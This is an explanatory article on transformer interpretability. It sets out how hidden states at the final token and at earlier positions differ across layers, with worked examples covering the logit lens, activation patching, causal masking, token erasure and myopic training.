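# How hidden states at the final token and at earlier tokens differ across the layers of a transformer

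## Layers, positions and reading a prediction before the last layer

A transformer language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. It keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token and revises all the vectors in a series of layers. The model produces its answer from the vector at the last token of the prompt, so researchers naturally look there first to learn what the model is computing. That vector depends on the vectors at earlier tokens, which pass through the same layers. In a question about Italy, for example, the word "Italy" usually comes before the last token. At a given layer, an earlier vector can contain quite different information from the last one, so a conclusion that holds at one token may fail at another.

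The models described here are decoder-only transformers, the design behind the GPT series. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the equations in full, and a short prompt is enough to illustrate what they do.

### One prompt through the layers

Suppose each word in the prompt "The capital of Italy is" is one token. The prompt then has five positions, counted from 1, with "Italy" at position 4 and "is" at position 5. Real tokenizers can split a word into several tokens. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a browser tool for looking inside such models. The model's vector for position t after layer ℓ is a hidden state, written h(ℓ,t).

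Before the first layer, the model looks up each token in an embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The row for "Italy" becomes h(0,4). In the largest GPT-2 model, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each row has 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position. At this stage, each hidden state contains no information about the other tokens, so h(0,5) contains nothing about Italy.

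Each layer then has two parts. The first is attention, which consists of several heads working in parallel. For position t, a head compares the vector there with the vectors at positions 1 to t and turns the comparisons into weights a(t,j), which are positive and sum to 1. It forms the weighted sum of the vectors, multiplies it by a learned matrix W_OV, and adds the result to the vector at t:

m(ℓ,t) = h(ℓ−1,t) + Σ_heads Σ_{j≤t} a(t,j) · h(ℓ−1,j) · W_OV

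A head at position 5 might, for example, put most of its weight on position 4 and so bring something about Italy into the vector at "is". The second part is the feed-forward block, two learned matrices with a nonlinear function g between them:

h(ℓ,t) = m(ℓ,t) + g(m(ℓ,t) · W_in) · W_out

No index other than t appears in that second formula. Attention is the communication between positions, as Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024), in *Formulation*, a set of course notes, put it, while the feed-forward block works on each position independently. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each block, by layer normalisation or a simpler variant; the formulas above leave this out.)

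Both parts add to the vector rather than replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at a position the residual stream. This sum is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so it can hold several kinds of information at once, and Elhage and colleagues believe that the stream at one position often uses part of its space for information about other tokens. So h(ℓ,4) may hold information about other tokens as well as "Italy". The trajectory of position t is the sequence h(0,t), h(1,t), … , h(L,t), from the embedding to the last layer L.

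After the last layer comes a final normalisation, and then the unembedding, a matrix W_U that turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which makes them probabilities:

p(t) = softmax(Norm(h(L,t)) · W_U)

For position 5, a competent model gives most of the probability to "Rome".

### The grid

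The hidden states can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each position and a row for each layer, and the embeddings at the bottom. The residual stream runs up each column. Only attention moves information between columns, and only from left to right, because the causal mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, implements the mask by setting the attention scores for later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

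Because of this rule, the states at positions 1 to 4 are the same whether the prompt continues with "is", "was" or a different sentence. Position 1 can attend only to itself (and its states are unusual in other ways too). Information takes a layer to move from one column to another, so what layer 10 computes at "Italy" is available at "is" from layer 11 onward. No attention block comes after h(L,4), the last state in the column for "Italy", so it can't affect any other column, including position 5, whose last state produces the answer. "Italy" can therefore affect the answer "Rome" only through its states at lower layers.

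Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which embeds each token and immediately unembeds it. Such a model can only learn which token tends to follow another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Given the prompt above, it would have to guess the next word from "is" alone.

### A prediction at every position

The formula for p(t) applies at each position, so the model makes five predictions here, though a user sees only one. The model predicts at every position because it is trained to. Ferrando and colleagues write the probability of a text as the product of each token's probability given all the tokens before it. Training raises this product over a large body of text, so each position receives its own correction, and the correct output at position t is token t+1.

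| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | capital | of | Italy | is |
| Token to predict | capital | of | Italy | is | Rome |

At position 3 the model has processed only "The capital of", so it can do no better than spread its probability over countries and other things that have capitals. At position 4 it should give a high probability to a verb or a comma. None of these predictions helps someone who has asked about Italy. Text-generation software picks a token from the distribution at position 5, appends it to the text and runs the model again, discarding the other four distributions. Position 5 is called the answer position because its distribution gives the first token of the answer.

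The offset is easy to overlook. Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for thirteen philosophy graduate students, most of whom had met language models only as users, and found them confused that the model predicts at every position instead of only at the end. Unplanned discussion of this point took up much of the session. The offset matters because one vector in the column above "Italy" has to support the prediction of the next token, something like "is", and also carry the fact that the country is Italy for use at the answer position.

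### The logit lens

Since every layer produces a vector of the same size, one can apply the final normalisation and the unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers did not exist. A writer under the name nostalgebraist introduced this technique in 2020, in the post *interpreting GPT*, and called it the logit lens:

q(ℓ,t) = softmax(Norm(h(ℓ,t)) · W_U)

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) derives the logit lens from the residual sum. The final state h(L,t) equals h(ℓ,t) plus everything that layers ℓ+1 to L add, and setting those additions to zero gives the formula. The lens therefore measures how close a state already is to one that the unembedding can turn into the answer, and does not estimate how the later layers would change that state. For this reason, *Do Transformers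 Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of a trained alternative.

The lens is not mathematically guaranteed to give meaningful results. As *interpreting GPT* points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then produce nonsense. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. A residual network can easily pass a vector on unchanged, which tends to keep all layers in the same coordinates, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. In GPT-2 the lens often gives nonsense or shallow guesses in the early layers, then words that get closer and closer to the final output. After "model with 175", in a passage about GPT-3, the readout was "million" at middle layers and later a comma, while the correct word was "billion". Lenses can mislead,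 especially at early layers, but they take almost no computation and are useful for a first view of the grid.

### Measuring the distance to the final prediction

A lens readout is a distribution over the whole vocabulary, and to follow it through the layers one needs a number. Three are common. The rank measure takes the token that the model finally puts first and asks what place it has in the readout at layer ℓ. Top-1 agreement asks only whether that token is already in first place; over many prompts this becomes a percentage. KL divergence compares the two distributions in full:

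D(p‖q) = Σ_v p(v) · ln(p(v) / q(v))

where p is the final distribution, q the readout, and the sum runs over all tokens v. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as q gives less probability to the tokens that p favours.

Imagine a vocabulary of three tokens, "Rome", "Milan" and "the", and these invented readouts at position 5:

| Layer | Rome | Milan | the | Rank of "Rome" | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
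|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 3 | no | 1.10 |
| Middle | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2 | no | 0.43 |
| Late | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | yes | 0.20 |
| Final | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 | yes | 0 |

For the middle layer, the calculation is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.593 + 0 − 0.161, which is 0.432. The late layer already ranks the right token first, so rank and agreement show no further change, although the model has yet to raise "Rome" from 0.40 to 0.70. Only the KL divergence measures this remaining difference. However, it depends on the order of the two distributions, and exchanging p and q for the middle layer gives 0.55 instead of 0.43. The KL divergence is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and an addendum to *interpreting GPT* withdraws the picture of a readout moving along a path toward the output for this reason.

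Researchers define these measures differently, so percentages from different papers may not be comparable. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026), for instance, counts a layer as correct if the final layer's top token is among its own top three. By that looser standard, Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes speech as input, reaches 40% in its middle layers and climbs toward 100% from layer 21 onward.

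All three measures compare the readout with the model's own final output, whether or not that output is correct. Curth and colleagues, who gave models puzzles about family relationships, also scored the readouts against the correct answer, and the two comparisons can give very different results. On stories with ten links, Phi-4-Reasoning had up to 50% of the answers right at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where the top prediction was often a blank line of underscores. The researchers suspect that the model expected a different prompt format. The measures also compare each readout with the final prediction at the same position. At "Italy", that prediction may be "is", and a low rank for "is" doesn't show how much information about Rome the state contains.

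### Whether information is present and whether the model uses it

The lens is one of several instruments, and the others differ from it in what they can establish.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property, such as the country in the question, from hidden states at a chosen layer and position. If it succeeds on new examples, the states contain information about that property in a form the probe can extract.

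Patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with a state from another run and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If the output moves toward the other run's output, the inserted state carried information the output depends on.

Ablation removes the contribution of a hidden state or component by replacing it with zeros, an average over many inputs or a noisy version of itself. If the output changes, the model was relying on what the researcher removed.

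Probes can show that information is present, while patching and ablation can show that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues warn that even a highly accurate probe gives only a correlation, and that the probe may have learned the task itself instead of finding the solution in the model. The logit lens also shows only that information is present, since the unembedding can be regarded as a ready-made probe with one class for each token in the vocabulary. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, therefore treats lens readouts as a sign of what is decodable, not as direct causal evidence. Interventions have weaknesses too. Replacing activations with zeros or noise can produce states unlike any that the model normally encounters, and the damage may then result from how unusual those states are. Later components sometimes compensate for a missing one, so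 the absence of an effect is weak evidence that the model did not use the missing component.

Patching fits the grid particularly well, because a researcher can do it cell by cell. Run the model on "The capital of Italy is" and on "The capital of France is", and in each case record d, the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris". Then repeat the France run with one hidden state from the Italy run in place. Curth and colleagues score such a patch by the share of the original difference that it restores, counting negative values as zero:

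recovery = (d_patched − d_France) / (d_Italy − d_France)

If d is 4 for Italy, −4 for France and 2 after the patch, recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. The causal mask determines the result for some cells in advance. Patching positions 1 to 3 has no effect because the two prompts are identical up to that point. Patching h(0,4) gives full recovery because the country is the only difference between the prompts. Patching h(L,5) also gives full recovery because the model computes the answer directly from it. Patching h(L,4) has no effect. The cells between these have to be measured.

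Lincroft and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and applied the lens at "Tower" after layer 20. "France" ranked first and "Paris" third, although the next word in the prompt is "is". When they copied that one state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", at the last token of "Colosseum", the output at the end of the prompt changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This shows that changing one state at an intermediate layer can change what the model outputs several positions later. It doesn't show that the information was stored only at that layer and position, or that the same layer and position would matter for another pair of prompts.

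## What "final token" means

In the Colosseum experiment, Lincroft and colleagues changed the state at the last token of "Colosseum" and then looked at the output at "of", the last token of the prompt. Researchers use "final token" or "last token" for both, and sometimes for something else.

The last token of a prompt is where the model predicts the answer, such as "is" in "The capital of Italy is". The last token of a word or name completes it, often well before the end of the prompt. The last token of a training sequence is where the text stops, usually because developers cut training text into pieces of fixed length. No later position attends to this token, so training never adjusts its state to help a later prediction. One token can be final in more than one way. In the prompt "The capital of Italy", "Italy" ends both the prompt and the name.

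### The causal-mask argument

A causal decoder gives the last token of a prompt no special treatment. The argument has two premises:

1. The mask hides later tokens. At every layer, position t attends only to positions 1 to t.
2. All positions share weights. The same matrices apply everywhere, whether or not t happens to be last.

It follows that h(ℓ,t) depends only on tokens 1 to t. This is true at layer 0, where h(0,t) depends only on token t and its position number. Now suppose that after layer ℓ−1 the states at positions 1 to t depend only on tokens 1 to t. At layer ℓ, attention at position t combines only those states, and the softmax that sets the weights a(t,j) sums only over them. The feed-forward block then uses only the vector at t. So h(ℓ,t) depends only on tokens 1 to t, and the same step works for every layer up to L.

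The conclusion depends mostly on the first premise. The second rules out a model that applies a different matrix at whichever position is last. In such a model, adding a word after "is" would change the state at "is", even though "is" can't attend to the new word.

In an ordinary decoder, the states at "Italy" are the same whatever follows, apart from small rounding differences, and every position is the final one in its own prefix. Any difference between the states at "Italy" and "is" must come from the tokens themselves and what precedes them, not from either token being last.

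*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) uses this property to reconstruct a prompt from its hidden states at a single layer. The algorithm tries vocabulary tokens at position 1 until one produces the observed state. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at position 2, and so on to the end. The method would fail if h(ℓ,2) depended on token 3, because the algorithm has not yet recovered token 3 when it searches position 2. In the paper's tests, the algorithm recovered the exact text.

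### Where the premises fail

Bidirectional encoders such as BERT have no causal mask. Every position attends to the whole text, so a word added at the end can change every state above the embeddings. The first premise is therefore false for these models, and the conclusion does not hold.

In prefix models, positions in an opening stretch of text, the prefix, attend to one another in both directions, and later positions follow the causal rule. Lengthening the prefix can change all the states in it, but text added after the prefix does not change the states at earlier positions, so the argument holds from the end of the prefix onward.

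Padding doesn't change the argument if the software handles it correctly. To run several prompts at once, software fills the shorter ones with dummy tokens. If the padding is on the right, the causal mask already stops the real tokens from attending to it, but the last column of the array holds a dummy token for each padded prompt, so reading that column misses the answer position. Padding on the left puts the final real token in the last column, but the software needs another mask to stop real tokens from attending to the padding before them. In models with absolute position numbers, it must also start counting at the first real token.

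It is less obvious whether the premises hold for a mixture-of-experts model, which has several alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that assigns tokens to them. Both premises hold if the router scores each token separately. In expert-choice routing, however, each expert takes the highest-scoring tokens from the whole sequence. A new token at the end can then displace an earlier one and change its state, even though every attention layer has a causal mask. Limits on how many tokens an expert accepts can cause the same problem, even between unrelated prompts that the software processes together. Some methods for extending the context also change earlier states, because they rescale the position encoding according to the total length of the text. Running a prompt with and without extra text and comparing the states is a direct check for any of these effects.

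### What does differ between positions

Position 5 has five states to combine and position 500 has five hundred. If a head gave them all equal scores, each would get a weight of 1/t. Many current models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which make the score between two positions depend on their distance and not on their absolute place. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, show that absolute position gets in anyway. If the score at distance d is f(d), the attention weight is

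a(t,j) = exp(f(t−j)) / Σ_{d=0}^{t−1} exp(f(d))

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator has t terms. To measure the effect, they tested how much adding absolute positions to distance improves predictions of attention. Almost all of the improvement came from the first few positions; it fell about fourfold after the first five and was small beyond the first 25. Within the first five, they attribute 80% of the improvement to the mask in a Qwen model, 62% in a Llama model and 49% in a Mistral model. These shares are approximate because they were estimated by removing the mask without retraining, which also changes the hidden states. This evidence suggests that the number of visible tokens alone hardly distinguishes the last position of a long prompt from the one before it.

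The identity of the token matters too, because the column above "is" starts from the embedding of "is". Prompts tend to end in certain kinds of token: a verb, a preposition, a colon or, in chat models, a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, found that frequent tokens change more from layer to layer than rare ones, although in their language model the difference shrank toward the top. Rare tokens had more influence on other tokens, measured by blocking the others' attention to one token at one layer and recording how much their representations changed. Comparing "is" with "Italy" therefore also means comparing a very frequent word with a rarer one.

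Positions also differ in whether later computation uses their states. No attention block follows h(L,4), so whatever layer L adds at "Italy" affects only the prediction made there, and software that needs only the answer could skip that computation. In generated text, h(L,t) also affects later positions indirectly, because it sets the probabilities from which the software picks token t+1, and that token affects everything after it. In a prompt, h(L,t) has no such effect because the user has already fixed token t+1.

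The answer position is last only until the model produces "Rome" and continues generating. Position 6 can then attend to the states at "is", just as "is" attended to those at "Italy". Only the last token of a training sequence or of a finished text has no later position that can attend to it.

### Counting routes through the grid

Information about token j can reach the answer position by various routes. A route starts at h(0,j), and at each layer it either stays in its column or moves to a later one. With L layers it passes through L−1 intermediate positions, which can never decrease and must lie between j and t. The number of such sequences is

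C(t−j+L−1, L−1)

where C(n,r) is the number of ways to choose r things from n. From "Italy" to "is" there is one step to take. In a model with four layers it can happen at any of the four, so there are C(4,3) = 4 routes. From "is" to itself there is only the route straight up.

| Position j | Token | Routes to position 5 | Share of influence in a simple model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 35 | 0.44 |
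| 2 | capital | 20 | 0.21 |
| 3 | of | 10 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Italy | 4 | 0.09 |
| 5 | is | 1 | 0.13 |

The number of routes grows very quickly. In a model with 32 layers and an input of 100 tokens, there are nearly 10³⁰ routes from the first token to the last, but only one from the last token to itself.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, connect such routes to influence. They ask how much the final state at the last position, y(t), changes when the embedding at position j changes slightly, and they prove an upper bound:

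‖∂y(t) / ∂h(0,j)‖ ≤ C · Σ_routes Π_layers ā

Here C is a constant, and each route contributes the product of its factors ā, one per layer. When a route moves to another token, the factor is a/β, where a is the attention weight and β is a constant that stands in for normalisation. When it stays at the same token, the factor is a/β + 1, where the 1 comes from the residual connection. The proof treats the attention weights as fixed, although in a real model they depend on the input.

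Early tokens have more terms in this sum, so the upper bound on their influence is higher, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee more influence. Barbero and colleagues point out that attention preserves the last token only if that token attends strongly to itself at every layer. But the residual connection also preserves it, by adding to every factor on its single route and making each one greater than 1. Factors for moves to another column don't get this addition, so they are small when attention is spread over many tokens.

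The last column of the table illustrates this, using a model from Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*. At each layer, every position mixes its own state with the plain average of all the states it can see, roughly as an untrained network does. Let M be the matrix of those averages, with 1/t in each visible entry of row t. One layer is then

N = (1−α) · I + α · M

and the influence of position j on position t after L layers is the entry of N^L in row t and column j. The shares in the table are for α = ½. "The" has 35 times as many routes as "is" but only about 3.4 times its influence, and "is" has more influence than "Italy" with a quarter of the routes. Adding layers gradually moves the influence to the first token. Barbero and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely many layers, with the same half-and-half mixing and the same attention at each layer, only the first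 token matters.

Chowdhury measured how sensitive the last state was to each of 2,048 input tokens in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B, which has 24 layers. Sensitivity was high at the start and low in the middle, with a spike at the last token itself. Training kept the overall shape and added spikes at the boundaries between documents. This bears on the finding that language models retrieve facts better from the beginning or end of a long text than from the middle. Barbero and colleagues attribute the advantage of late tokens to a preference for recent text learned in training. The spike in the untrained network means that the very last token has an advantage even before training, though Chowdhury doesn't claim that sensitivity measures retrieval accuracy.

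We can't determine from the counts or the averages what a trained model does with a particular prompt. A head at "is" may put nearly all its weight on "Italy", and then one of the four routes from "Italy" matters more than all 35 from "The". Contributions along different routes can also cancel. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 to copy the last digit of a string of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. Copying the first digit of a string that began with a zero was easier, as we would expect from the route counts. But telling the model to check carefully also helped, and such a hint can change where the model attends without giving the last digit more routes than the first. Finding out which routes carry the answer requires intervening on the states.

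### How similar two last states can become

Barbero and colleagues also prove a result about the last position that they call representational collapse. It concerns two prompts that are identical except that the second repeats the last token once more. If the tokens' vectors are bounded and position information fades to zero with distance, the final states at their last tokens become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow.

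The proof goes layer by layer. Both last columns start from the same embedding, so the residual connection adds the same vector to both. The extra token changes the attention weights, but this change shrinks as the number of tokens grows. The states are therefore nearly equal after the first layer, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Because every position is final for its own prefix, the result also holds for a run of repeated tokens in the middle of a longer text.

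Computers store hidden states with limited precision, so the final-token states of two similar sequences can become indistinguishable if the sequences are long enough. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in two strings, one of them a digit longer. The difference between the final-token states approached the limit of machine precision at around 50 digits. The states converged more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

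This result is compatible with the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues. They prove that, for a model with smooth activation functions, random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. Barbero and colleagues prove that the difference between two states can become arbitrarily small, which is possible even if it never reaches zero. Rounding may erase a difference that exists in exact arithmetic, and a difference that survives may still be too small for the model to give two different answers.

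### Does a token's identity fade with depth?

The column above "Italy" has to predict the next word, so its higher layers might lose the information that its own token is "Italy". Voita and colleagues tested whether this loss depends on the training objective. They trained six-layer transformers with the same architecture, data and initial weights on three tasks: predicting the next word, filling in masked words, and translation. For translation they examined only the encoder, which processes the source sentence.

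Then they collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens, grouped the states at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between cluster and token, which measures how much you learn about the token from knowing its cluster. This information fell steadily with depth in the next-word model and much less in the translation encoder. In the masked-word model it fell at first, then recovered over the top two layers, where the model has to predict the word at that position. A second test, which checked whether a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same word, gave very similar curves.

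So a token's identity fades in a next-word model because the top layers have to predict a different token, not because of depth alone. This happens at every position, including the last. Voita and colleagues note that a state in a language model also has to supply information to later tokens, so it is useful for the state to keep some information that its own prediction doesn't need.

These were small models from 2019, but newer ones show a similar shift. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, applied the logit lens to 1,000 Wikipedia passages in Gemma-2-2B and checked whether the top five tokens included the current token or the next one. The states went from resembling the current token to resembling the next at around layer 17 of 26. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B made the same transition at other depths. The depth also varied a lot between tokens.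 In a passage about the Fourier transform, the readout at "musical" was still "musical" at layer 20, but the readout at the next word, "chord", had moved away from "chord" by layer 11. Comparing two positions at one layer may therefore mean comparing different stages of the same process.

Lys and colleagues suspect that leftover information about the current token interferes with prediction. They trained small GPT-2-style models with weaker residual connections at chosen layers and saw modest gains. For example, the score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, rose from 32.99 to 33.52. Among the fixed changes, weakening the connection at the first layer worked best, which fits poorly with the idea that the harm comes from the current token's identity persisting too long.

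### The last token of a word or name

Tokenizers often split names into pieces that mean little by themselves, so the model has to combine information from several positions. Because of the mask, the state at "Space" can't contain the fact that the text is about the Space Needle unless earlier text indicates it; "Space Station" would produce the same state. The last token of the name is the first position with access to all the pieces, and in studies of factual recall, information about the subject often collects there.

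In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) asked whether the state at that position still contains the pieces. They trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of mixed text, at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, to identify the current token, the next token, or one of the three before it. They then tested the probes on factual prompts that the models completed correctly (5,063 for Llama-2-7b).

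Probe accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually with depth at most tokens, but dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name. In "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon could not recover either word from the state at "Wars". The drop was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of names. Single-token names didn't lose the preceding token this way either, so the effect seems to come from combining several tokens. The last tokens of ordinary words that the tokenizer had split, such as "northeastern", showed the same pattern.

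Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and suggest that the model overwrites the pieces with a representation of the whole. The word "erasure" overstates the evidence, because a linear probe trained on general text can also fail when the information is still present in a form the probe can't extract. The theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that different prefixes almost never produce exactly the same state. The pieces also remain available in their own columns, where later positions can attend to them.

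The drop also does not reliably identify names. Feucht and colleagues turned it into a score and used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into units. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the sequences they recovered in Llama-2-7b, but only 5% in Llama-3-8b. In both models, the method missed nearly all such words and names in the articles. The study covers two Llama models and names that the models had already learned.

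*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives stronger evidence that the model combines the pieces at the last token. Busigin and Pinter split English words that a model normally processes as one token, then compared the late-layer state at the last piece with the state for the intact word. In Llama-2-7B, "po" + "or" gave a state close to that of "poor", but "err" + "or" did not give a state close to that of "error". The second piece is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the first piece through attention.

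They then patched the output of the second layer's attention at "or" from the successful run into the failed one. Over 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to the state for the source word, here "poor". For pairs with the same first piece and different second pieces, patching the attention output closed 1% of the gap, while patching the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the piece at the last position. Across twelve models, this took one to five layers with RoPE and five to ten with learned position vectors. The method needs a single-token version of each word for comparison, so it can't be applied directly to names like "Colosseum" that don't have one.

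The model also can't determine at "York" whether the name has ended, because its states there depend only on the text so far and are the same in "New York is" and "New York Times". A researcher who selects the last tokens of names uses the later text to identify them.

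## Why training shapes a hidden state for later positions too

In "The capital of Italy is Rome", training scores the model at "Italy" only on predicting "is", but the hidden state there also carries information needed to predict "Rome". The prediction of "Rome" depends on earlier states through attention, so training can also lower the loss on "Rome" by making the state at "Italy" more useful.

### A sum over pairs of positions

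The loss at position j is −ln of the probability that the model gives to token j+1. Training computes the gradient of the summed losses, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the sum, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This calculation runs backwards from each loss. From the loss at "is", it goes down the column for "is" and crosses into the column for "Italy" wherever a head at "is" attends to "Italy". If the attention weight on "Italy" is close to zero, the gradient along that link is also close to zero.

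Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, imagine that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θ_i. A real model uses the same weights everywhere, so its gradient is the sum over all the copies:

gradient = Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂loss_j / ∂θ_i

Each term measures how the computation at position i affects the loss at position j. The causal mask rules out pairs with i > j. That leaves 15 pairs for this sentence:

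| Computation at | Loss at "The" | Loss at "capital" | Loss at "of" | Loss at "Italy" | Loss at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | own | later | later | later | later |
| capital | – | own | later | later | later |
| of | – | – | own | later | later |
| Italy | – | – | – | own | later |
| is | – | – | – | – | own |

The diagonal terms train each position to predict its own next token, and the off-diagonal terms train it to help later predictions. In the row for "Italy", the diagonal term trains the hidden state to make "is" more likely, and the off-diagonal term trains it to help the model produce "Rome" at the next position.

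Wu and colleagues measured the diagonal and off-diagonal parts at successive training checkpoints of the open model Pythia-410M. The diagonal part was consistently larger, even though a long text has far more off-diagonal terms than diagonal ones.

A hidden state gets no off-diagonal terms if no later position can attend to it, which is the case at the last token of a training sequence and after the last layer. Training has still shaped the state at the answer position for later positions too. A user's prompt may end in "is", but in training texts the word usually stands in the middle of a sentence, where later positions can attend to it.

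### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Every transformer trained in this way has off-diagonal terms, but they might make little difference to what it learns. Wu and colleagues consider two explanations for the useful information in earlier states. According to the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes something at one position that doesn't help the prediction there but helps later ones. According to the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features most useful for the current prediction happen to be useful for later ones as well.

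For example, the information that "Italy" names a country helps the model predict the next token at "Italy" and is still useful at "is", so it would be a breadcrumb. The name of the capital hardly affects whether "is" or a comma follows, so if the model works it out at "Italy", pre-caching is a possible explanation. The 2023 study *Future Lens* decoded future tokens from a single state, but this method can't distinguish between the two hypotheses, because it would sometimes work under either one.

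To separate them, Wu and colleagues removed the off-diagonal terms, a procedure they call myopic training. The model runs as usual and can attend to the past, but the gradient calculation treats the hidden states at earlier positions as constants. Training can then improve how a position uses earlier states, but not change those states for its benefit. The researchers call the resulting difference in loss the myopia gap:

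myopia gap = lowest loss of a myopic model − lowest loss of an ordinary model

If breadcrumbs are enough, the gap should be small. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to a myopic model under certain conditions, including that the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, so the theorem is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it converges to a myopic model in practice.

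### A task that requires pre-caching

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which breadcrumbs would not be enough. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and a random bit z_n that is 1 with probability p. It has to output

y_n = z_n · Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10·x_{n−i}) + (1−z_n) · x_n

The model must copy the current number when the bit is 0, and sum sin(10·x) over the previous ten numbers when it is 1. The value sin(10·x_n) is never part of y_n, so computing it at position n doesn't help the model produce that output.

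A transformer with two layers can solve the task by computing sin(10·x_n) at every position in the first layer and using attention in the second to add up the ten stored values. A model that hasn't stored the sines has to collect ten raw numbers and compute the sum in one feed-forward block, which is much harder. The researchers trained two-layer models both ways and measured the Huber loss, an error measure that penalises large errors less than squared error does, divided by p:

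| p | Ordinary training | Myopic training | Myopic loss as a multiple of ordinary (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.096 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.97 | 61 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 1.03 | 340 |
| 1.0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 | 170 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so at p = 1 the myopic model learned nothing useful. At p = 0.01, there is about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) that none of the next ten positions needs a particular sine, but ordinary training still taught the model to compute it.

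Linear probes could recover sin(10·x_n) from the state after the first layer, but could recover the sines from earlier positions only after the second, as the two-step solution would require. x_n and sin(10·x_n) have almost no linear correlation, so a linear probe can't work out the sine from the raw number, and the model must have computed it.

### The gap in language models

Ordinary text may seldom make pre-caching so valuable. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) from scratch on 4.6 million passages, cut to 64 tokens each. They compared four versions:

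| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the myopic model gives the correct token a probability about 11% lower on average (a geometric mean) than the ordinary model does. Access to the past lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. About 94% of the benefit therefore remains when nothing trains the earlier states to be useful later.

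The local myopic model is used to measure how much pre-caching worsens the prediction at the current position. It uses past hidden states from the trained ordinary model, but its own weights are trained only on the current prediction. It therefore gets any pre-cached information without computing any for later positions. If pre-caching took up much of the ordinary model's capacity, the local myopic model should do much better, but it improves by only 0.02.

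On text from books, the myopic model had a lower loss than the ordinary one at the start of a sequence but quickly fell behind. Near the start, there is little earlier text to use, and all of the myopic model's computation can go toward predicting the next token. Further along, the ordinary model benefits from information it computed at earlier positions for later use.

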